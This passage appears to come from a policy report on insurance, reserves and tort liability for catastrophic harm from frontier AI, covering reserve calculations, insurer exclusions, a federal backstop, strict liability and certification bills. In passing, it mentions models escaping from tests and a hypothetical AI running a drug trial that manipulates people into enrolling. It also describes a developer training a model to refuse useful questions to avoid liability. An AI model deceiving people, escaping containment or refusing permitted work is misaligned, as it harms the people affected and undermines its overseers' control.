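### Applying the 1-in-200 rule

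Solvency II requires European insurers to hold enough money to survive 199 years out of 200. Suppose a regulator applied this rule to a frontier developer and counted only losses above $1 billion, the dollar threshold in most of the recent bills. The regulator would need to know the yearly chance of such a loss, p, and how large these losses tend to be.

Statisticians often describe extreme losses with the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who used it to describe incomes. Here it means that the chance of a loss exceeding x billion dollars, once it has passed $1 billion, is

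1 ÷ x^a.

The number a, called the tail index, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 2, 1 in 100 of these losses exceeds $10 billion, compared with almost a third if a is 0.5.

The chance of a loss above x billion dollars in any one year is therefore p ÷ x^a. The developer must hold the sum at which this chance falls to 0.5%, which is

x = (p ÷ 0.005)^(1/a).

If p is 1%, then p ÷ 0.005 is 2. The developer must hold $2^(1/2) billion, or about $1.4 billion, if a is 2, and $2^2 billion, or $4 billion, if a is 0.5. The table also gives the average amount an insurer would pay out each year if it covered these losses up to $200 billion. That amount is roughly the lowest premium it could charge.

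| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | Required sum if a = 2 | Required sum if a = 0.5 | Average payout if a = 2 | Average payout if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $0 | $0 | $8 million | $109 million |
| 1% | $1.4 billion | $4 billion | $20 million | $273 million |
| 5% | $3.2 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $1.36 billion |

The rule requires nothing in the first row for the same reason it required nothing for the rare $1 billion loss in the earlier insurance example. The developer already gets through 99.6% of years without a catastrophe, so the rule ignores these catastrophes, even though about 7% of them would exceed $200 billion if a is 0.5.

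A regulator could close this gap by requiring enough money to cover the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. With a yearly chance of 0.4%, that comes to $1.6 billion if a is 2. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because enormous losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. Real losses can't be infinite, so the regulator would have to choose the largest loss to consider. If a is 0.5, capping each loss at $200 billion would make the required sum about $22 billion. Raising the cap to $16 trillion, one estimate of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, would make it about $200 billion.

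Experience would narrow these figures very slowly. Even if a developer had a 5% chance each year of a loss above $1 billion, it would have a 60% chance of going ten years without one. It would take about 299 years without such a loss to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%. Five similar developers could provide that evidence in 60 years, but only if their models did not become more dangerous over that time.

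The tail index is harder still to estimate, because doing so requires loss data from actual catastrophes. Suppose three occurred, with losses of $2 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion. The standard estimate of a, which is the number of losses divided by the sum of their natural logarithms (with losses measured in billions), would be about 0.73. With a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the developer would have to hold $23 billion. If the largest loss had been only $3 billion, the estimate would be about 1.04 and the required sum would fall by $14 billion, to $9 billion.

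AI losses short of catastrophe already vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. An actuary would not normally put such different kinds of harm in the same data set, but the range helps to explain why insurers can't say what a typical AI claim costs.

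### Whether insurers could do better

Insurers price some risks without much history, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that leaving the problem to them, as a legislature might, would fail for many AI risks, including catastrophes. Their argument rests on four premises drawn from more than 20 years of insurance against cyberattacks.

Insurers will lack data on AI losses, as they once did on cyberattacks. Most organisations did not have to report cyberattacks and kept quiet about them to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early cyber policies therefore covered little except breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to report. Even insurers with years of claims could be badly wrong, and an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. AI losses may be harder to track, because the victim of a cyberattack may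 never learn that the attacker used a model to write the code.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live model as often as they like, while putting a working reactor through a serious accident is expensive. Trout adds that insurers judged nuclear risk well with very little data. By the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the period estimated one per 20,000 years.

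The nuclear example suggests that insurers can estimate how often accidents will happen, but it doesn't show that they can estimate the size of the worst ones. In the table above, an insurer that correctly put the yearly chance at 5% would still have to choose between $3.2 billion and $100 billion. Nuclear insurers were also estimating the risk of machines that stayed much the same for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can show that an attacker could get help with a virus, but not how many attackers will try or how many people they will kill.

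Schwarcz and Wolff's second premise is that insurers can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed important details, such as how a company had configured its encryption. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount. Insurers that looked more closely risked losing customers to less demanding competitors.

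Cyber insurers have since improved. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. But these scans look for familiar weaknesses in ordinary software. Frontier developers restrict access to their most dangerous models, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in an analysis cited by CSIS that underwriters could not evaluate such models at all.

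The third premise is that nobody knows which safeguards work. Cyber insurers demanded firewalls and encryption without good evidence of how much each one helped. Their claims files often didn't record what protection a customer had, sometimes because the lawyers managing the investigation feared that a plaintiff would obtain the record. There is even less agreement about AI safeguards, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing, so an insurer might require the wrong ones.

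The fourth is that one failure could produce more claims than insurers can pay. An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit customers in every country and industry at once, like the shared software flaw in the earlier example of 10,000 policies. Cyber insurers responded by limiting how much risk they took on and keeping deductibles high. A few AI companies now supply models to thousands of businesses, which concentrates risk similarly.

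Trout accepts that pooling works badly for catastrophes but draws the opposite conclusion about safety. Trout argues that an insurer that can't spread a loss has to prevent it, so it has a strong reason to study how disasters might happen and to watch its customers closely. This would follow if insurers had already sold large policies, but an insurer that can't spread a loss may also refuse to cover it.

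Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from their four premises that insurers would help developers limit their liability without making their models much safer. An insurer might pay for lawyers to keep an investigation confidential, or require a safety procedure that looks good in court but prevents few accidents. Their conclusion doesn't cover risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and visible enough for insurers to model. They also admit that regulators would struggle to choose safeguards for some of the same reasons. Their main recommendation is to make companies report incidents, which would eventually supply the missing data.

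### Moral hazard

The dispute is partly about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for their losses. A driver whose policy covers theft in full may stop locking the car. Insurers counter this with deductibles, inspections, lower premiums for careful customers and refusals to pay claims after reckless behaviour. Insurance reduces accidents only if these measures prevent more of them than moral hazard causes.

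Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when it leads to less harm than liability alone would. Whether this happens depends first on how much care companies take without insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make it less careful or leave it unchanged. If it takes too little, a demanding insurer may make it more careful.

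Trout thinks that AI developers take too little care, partly because they could not pay for the worst harms and are racing one another. One company's disaster could damage every developer's reputation, so each would rather let the others pay to prevent it. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it, a problem economists call charity hazard. Insurance has more potential against accidents that injure strangers than against those that injure customers, because customers can punish a developer for an unsafe product by buying another one.

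Trout's proposed pool of AI insurers would have a reason to pay for safety research, much as a fire insurer that covers a whole street has a reason to encourage everyone to build in brick. A brick house is less likely to set the neighbouring houses alight, but its owner isn't paid for protecting them. The insurer gains from that protection because it pays fewer claims when fires don't spread.

Insurers could reduce harm, but they may not do so. Trout thinks the best chance is a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. This would need a carefully designed legal mandate. The mandate should exclude pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, because they are not independent enough to discipline their owners. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which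 sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Trout argues that even crude premiums could help, because they would at least rise with a company's activity. Suppose an insurer charged $50 million for each new model, however well the developer had tested it. A developer that expected a model to earn $30 million would not release it. But the developer would gain nothing from a $10 million test that prevented $40 million of expected harm, because the premium would stay at $50 million. Crude premiums can therefore reduce the number of risky models without making any of them safer. The average premium also has to be about right. An insurer could easily charge far too little to deter developers, or enough to stop projects that were worth their risk, because the payouts in the table range from $8 million to $1.36 billion a year.

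Any such effect depends on what developers would owe. Weil and Arnold argue that insurance needs liability behind it, even when the insurance is compulsory. If gaps in tort law, a safe harbour or weak enforcement protect developers from liability, premiums no longer reflect the risk.

Suppose a developer's model causes $1 billion of expected harm a year, but victims can recover only a fifth of it. An insurer would charge a premium of about $200 million. A precaution that cost $300 million and halved the harm would prevent $500 million of harm to society but save the developer only $100 million in premiums, so the developer would not take it. Requiring a larger policy would not change this, because the insurer would still expect to pay only the claims that succeed.

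Trout agrees that liability matters and argues that strict liability would give insurers more reason to prevent accidents and less reason to spend money on disputes about fault. Trout cites workers' compensation as a precedent. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved during that time, so insurers weren't responsible for all of the decline. Injuries also happened every day, so insurers could see quite quickly whether a new machine guard worked.

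Weil and Arnold's argument against taxing AI risk also raises a difficulty for compulsory insurance. They compare liability to a carbon tax, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do, but they reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. Liability avoids this problem because a court can assess the harm after it happens. An insurer, however, must set the premium before any harm occurs. Weil and Arnold acknowledge that some AI risks are difficult to model, which may limit what insurance can do. A reserve has the same limitation, since someone must choose its size in advance.

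### What insurers were selling in 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to this uncertainty by trying to avoid it. Many businesses hold older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so an insurer may have to pay AI claims that it never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. In January 2026, American insurers gained access to standard wording that removes some of this cover from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

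Hunton, a law firm that advises policyholders, reports in *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose its cover because a patient's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

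These numbers overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn so far. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and AIG, one of the companies that filed, has said it has no current plans to do so. Hunton describes the rollout as limited and thinks policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, which insurers could also apply to AI.

Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, but in small amounts.

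| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Harm from AI agents, if the customer passes an audit against AIUC's own standard | Up to $50 million |
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |

The Munich Re figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* and the other two from CSIS. Covering a $200 billion blackout would take 4,000 policies of $50 million, all paying out at once. Some policies would not cover the most worrying accidents at all. Hunton notes that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Both kinds of policy might exclude a model that escaped from a test.

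Frontier developers can buy more cover than this, though not nearly enough for a catastrophe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report of October 2025, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. OpenAI was considering insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. CSIS says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. A captive can keep money in a separate subsidiary, but the money still comes from the developer, and setting it aside requires the same estimate of the possible loss.

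The shortage exists despite demand from developers. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. He has an interest in saying so, as do the other insurers and brokers who describe a gap in the market. Developers also have an interest in calling their own cover inadequate when they seek government help, but they have less reason to do so when they ask investors for money.

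In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its initial public offering that victims could sue it over harm from its models and that its insurance might not be enough. It said that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to provide adequate cover for a catastrophic incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the insurance market for AI risks is "nascent and evolving" and that Anthropic might be unable to buy some cover at a reasonable price or at all.

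Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up nearly a third of the document. The insurance warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence of what insurers will sell, since Anthropic has tried to buy cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company's insurance did not pay all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also disclosed that Anthropic has promised to compensate other parties for certain losses without any upper limit.

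Anthropic could have afforded even the $100 billion in the table. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November, it raised another $107.3 billion from the share offering and a private sale to other companies.

But none of this money is set aside for victims. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If a catastrophe happened after the company had spent its cash, victims would be left with a claim on its data centres. The accounting rules in ASC 450 would not have required it to record a charge for the accident beforehand. A developer that can meet a reserve requirement now might therefore be unable to pay when an accident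 happens.

### A federal backstop in stages

CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the losses that private insurers can't. It points out that governments have done this for nuclear accidents and terrorism, where a single event could also cause too many losses at once. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme to share insurers' losses from terrorism.

The AI version would have three layers. CSIS takes its illustrative figures from a July 2026 report by AIUC and other companies, with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance or the developer's own funds would pay roughly the first $500 million. An industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. If the pool held $30 billion, the government would have to pay $169.5 billion after a $200 billion disaster, or 85% of the total.

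CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but delay taking on this risk until there are data to set the layers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would first build a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses to a similar aviation system. The law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Federal and state officials would also identify which AI losses insurers have excluded, because nobody currently has a national picture.

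Congress would then have to define the event that triggers payment, including the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies it. Without a clear definition, a lawsuit over the federal backstop could keep victims waiting for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion because they considered the attack an act of war, and they didn't settle until January 2024.

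CSIS recognises that the nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. About a hundred reactors operate in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at a single site. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. Investigators might have to work out how much of each loss came from the model and how much from the way a business used it.

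Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that ordinary policies were already paying some AI claims and that a specialised market would develop, as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop would cost nothing because it would never have to pay out. But even if no disaster ever occurs, a developer that expects the government to pay for the worst ones has less reason to prevent them. Contributions to the industry pool would preserve some of that incentive, but the pool would pay the same $30 billion for a $200 billion disaster as for a $100 billion one.

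Charging developers for the government's promise would reduce the subsidy, but setting the charge would require the same missing estimates. If there is a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion and the government covers losses between $30.5 billion and $200 billion, its average yearly payout would be about $280,000 with a tail index of 2 and about $172 million, more than 600 times as much, with a tail index of 0.5.

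The incident database might not settle which was closer. Within a few years, insurers could start using it to price coverage for frequent failures, such as chatbots that quote customers the wrong price. It could also reveal near misses, such as models that escaped from tests but did little damage. If catastrophes are larger versions of these events, the data would help to predict them. But a pandemic that began with a model's advice might have no smaller version to record. CSIS doesn't say how many years of data would be enough, or what Congress should do if a catastrophe happened first.

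CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored its report. Better verification could help insurers identify careful customers, but it would not help them estimate how much a disaster would cost.

### When no sum can be justified

A legislature could accept that nobody can calculate the right amount and choose one anyway, as Congress did when it settled on $560 million for nuclear accidents. It could still justify its choice without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, for example by asking how much emergency help the victims would need in the first month, or how large a payment developers could make without giving up safety research.

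Suppose the legislature required developers to hold $20 billion. Only 1 in 400 losses above $1 billion would exceed that amount if the tail index is 2, but more than 1 in 5 would if it is 0.5. The legislature could not know which index was correct, so it should not describe $20 billion as the amount a prudent developer would hold. A developer that held it would have obeyed a rule, but victims who recovered only part of their losses would have no reason to think that anyone had provided for them prudently.

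The prudence standard may instead imply that a developer should not train or release a model if it can't work out how much to hold in reserve against the harm the model could cause. Under Solvency II, insurers may buy only assets whose risks they can properly measure. Likewise, a trustee who could not tell whether an investment might lose $3 billion or $100 billion of the beneficiaries' money would be expected to avoid that investment.

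This reasoning would have stopped many useful technologies. Nobody had a loss record for the first nuclear power stations or passenger jets either. A trustee who turns down a risky share can usually buy a safer one, but there may be no substitute for a medicine that a more capable model would have helped to discover. A country that stopped its own developers might still face the same dangers from models built elsewhere.

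However, trustees and insurers must be prudent because they risk other people's money. Shareholders can bet their own savings on an unmeasured danger, but people who might die in an engineered epidemic have not agreed to take that risk. The case for stopping is therefore strongest for the models that could do the most harm to outsiders, and it weakens as the possible harm falls to an amount the developer could pay.

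Developers sometimes stop voluntarily. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A law requiring developers to stop would also need to set a condition for resuming. Waiting would not produce a record of losses, because an untrained model cannot cause accidents. The developer would have to rely on tests and on estimates of how a disaster might unfold, and the regulator would have to decide which results were good enough for training to resume.

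## Statutes that replace, define or limit the standard of care

Legislators can act before courts work out how carefully a frontier developer should behave. They can make a developer liable for a catastrophe however careful it was, let approved organisations define what counts as careful, protect developers from some lawsuits, or have a government agency enforce a duty of care. American legislators, scholars and lobbyists have proposed versions of all four. In September 2026 California enacted a law on independent safety audits, but it gives developers far less protection than its sponsors first wanted.

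### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Strict liability is also a borrowed standard. It goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. American courts developed the case into their rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting.

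Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles to applying this rule to frontier AI. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not caused by improper use. The current restatement of the law also excludes any activity in common use. As more companies train models that can help with cyberattacks, courts will find it harder to call the activity uncommon, even if it remains just as dangerous. A legislature can remove both obstacles.

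In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues for strict liability because courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone with a large SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. A developer that followed best practice would probably owe nothing, even if best practice was not good enough. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would have a reason to hold a model back until safeguards improved.

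Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to release a product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and thinks a developer that tried this would risk punitive damages. The reply works well for a model that no sensible company would release, but it is weaker for a very useful model with an unknown chance of causing a disaster, because a jury would have no reliable way to weigh the model's benefits against that risk.

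### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil would make developers pay earlier, when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company responsible would compensate those people and also pay punitive damages for the risk that such a deceptive system might have done something far worse.

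Suppose the catastrophe would cost H, and N near misses happen for every catastrophe. To make a developer bear the whole expected cost, a court would have to add punitive damages of

H ÷ N

to each near miss. For a $5 trillion catastrophe and 1,000 near misses, that comes to $5 billion each time, which a developer with $50 billion of assets could pay. With only ten near misses, it comes to $500 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that punitive damages would probably not deter the worst disasters if near misses are rare. In that case, Weil would consider making developers get approval before they release a model, as drug companies must.

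The proposal would also face legal difficulties. Courts normally award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the people in the drug trial received $10 million in compensation, a $5 billion punitive award would be 500 times as large. The court would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that had not happened, and it would have no more data than an insurer has.

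### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, a model bill that has no force unless a state legislature passes it. The bill declares developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. It makes developers strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, if their models cause catastrophic harm, which includes more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. Developers cannot argue in their defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

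If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for five years for any catastrophic harm it could reasonably have foreseen, including harm from modified versions. Cloud providers, universities and independent companies that build products on the model owe nothing under the Act, and a developer can't use a contract to pass its liability to them. Victims keep all their existing claims, including negligence.

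The main reason for the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims can't prove negligence when only the company that made a model has access to the evidence about its design, training and safety. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

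The threshold could produce odd results. If a developer's models caused $90 million of property damage every month, the total would not pass $1 billion until the twelfth month. The first victims would wait almost a year to find out whether they needed to prove carelessness.

The Act establishes who is liable but does not ensure that they can pay. It does not require developers to hold insurance or reserves, although the institute warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could cover.

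### Whether developers would withhold useful models

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit, as in the earlier example of a model that prevented more cybercrime than it enabled. In one of Ramakrishnan's own examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns how to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should pay merely because it released a model that teaches well.

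The ARCH Act would not apply to one stolen wallet, but a developer can't tell in advance which answers will contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose answering one type of question about software security earns the developer 1 cent, is worth $1 to the user and causes 10 cents of expected catastrophic harm. Society gains 91 cents from each answer. A strictly liable developer loses 9 cents, so it would train its model to refuse. Under negligence, a court could find that answering was reasonable.

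The economist Steven Shavell and Weil reply that the government should subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan counters that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. A developer with a $1 billion grant would still lose 9 cents on every answer and could keep the grant while refusing to answer. The government would have to pay for each useful type of answer separately, and no agency is likely to know enough to do that.

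Weil also argues that customers would pay higher prices for models whose benefits exceed their risks. In this example, a user who gains $1 should be willing to pay another 10 cents. Higher prices work less well if most of the benefit goes to people other than the customer, such as the millions who use a program after someone has fixed it. An English judge took a stricter view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. He said the public is better off without a dangerous machine whose earnings don't cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan offers vaccines as a counterexample, because liability costs have probably led their makers to withdraw or cut back valuable products.

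A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to say which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously surely does, but it is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complex code does, or in simple code only. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem by basing strict liability on the size of the harm. But it covers only models capable of causing harm on that scale, and developers could dispute in court whether their models are.

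### Whether strict liability would make developers careful

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a developer better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the expected costs.

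| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme. Negligence would do better if a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer could then avoid all liability by spending $50 million. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy, so negligence would do no better than strict liability.

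The difference between the two rules also shrinks as developers get richer. With the same figures, a developer would choose the comprehensive programme if it had more than $30 billion under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. The objection is therefore most serious for smaller companies, and a legislature could weaken it by requiring them to carry insurance.

Strict liability could also reduce transparency because, as with the malfunction doctrine, victims who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it. But it could make developers more willing to look for dangers. In the earlier example of a possible $100 billion epidemic, a developer with $50 billion saved $270 million under negligence by not doing a $20 million study. Under strict liability, its expected cost without the study would be $500 million (1% of $50 billion). If it did the study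 and installed the $400 million safeguard, its expected cost would be $470 million, including $50 million of remaining liability, so doing the study would save it $30 million.

The punitive damages Weil proposes could weaken that incentive. If a court could use a developer's own studies to show how large a risk the developer took, its lawyers might again advise against such studies.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

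In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes relying much less on courts. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit them once a year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims for harm resulting from other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped from an internal test and harmed strangers.

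Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for every crime committed with a computer. Ball thinks a general-purpose model has so many uses that making its developer pay for all the misuse would be like making it pay for the harms of civilisation itself. He also worries that judges and juries with no technical expertise would write the first AI safety standards, based on whichever accidents happened to reach court, and that one bad ruling could set American companies back by months in their competition with China.

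The comparison with telephones is imperfect, because a phone company only carries a criminal's message, whereas a model may write the code for an attack. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries that enjoy this protection are heavily regulated. Under his scheme, developers would have to meet a higher standard of care to get the same protection, and the scheme's effect would depend largely on how demanding that standard was.

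Private organisations that compete for members might lower their standards to attract them. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission cancel the licence of an organisation that had behaved negligently, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax organisations. But the commission might hesitate to use this power if one organisation had certified most of the industry.

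Ball would accept weaker versions of the scheme. Full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the protection could end. A neutral third party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit, because the estimate would determine which rule applied.

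### What California signed

SB 813 began as a stronger version of the same idea. Fathom sponsored the bill, and Ball was a fellow there, though he wrote his paper in a personal capacity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses the original bill, under which the state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

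The defence would have covered both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it. In the committee's example, a company puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. Because the software is certified, the pedestrian's family can't sue the company or the developer. The committee also thought that companies would do only what certification required and stop looking for new dangers. Supporters answered that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulators, and that independent experts could keep the standards up to date.

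Business groups and lawyers for accident victims both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a developer's compliance with good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards turned out to be poor. Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

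In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Victims could have overcome it with evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. Victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would probably have given developers little extra protection.

The governor signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), whether an audit "has been performed" under one of the standards the state identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Courts already treat compliance with technical standards similarly. Failing to follow one of the identified standards does not by itself make a developer liable, and no developer has to hire an auditor.

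The provision's wording could still make a difference. Some courts exclude evidence of compliance from strict products liability cases because they consider it irrelevant. A developer could now argue that California law makes its audit relevant in any lawsuit over harm from AI. The provision also refers to the fact that an audit took place and does not require the developer to have passed it. If an auditor found a serious flaw and the developer ignored it, the audit would probably help the victims.

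The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and says that the law takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until January 2028 to set the application requirements and the criteria that auditors must meet to become "independent verification organizations", and it must consider their expertise and independence. Developers can pay these organisations market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. That rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, though an auditor may still want to please a client to keep its business.

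CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that a companion bill became law on the same day. Ramos reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors. An auditor's registration would be weak evidence of how carefully its client had acted.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers without requiring a certificate. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore excuse ordinary negligence in the largest disasters, including a careless failure to notice a serious risk, but would not protect a developer that knew about such a risk and ignored it. The bill had not become law when the press reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported it. OpenAI argued that this approach would reduce serious risks while letting people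 and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules.

Publishing a report does not show that a developer's safeguards work. The California committee's general objection to immunity, that it takes away both compensation for victims and a reason for companies to prevent harm, also applies here. Under SB 3444, a developer would have less reason to pay for precautions beyond those needed to avoid a finding of recklessness.

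A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would offer narrower protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would protect developers from liability for errors an AI product makes when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

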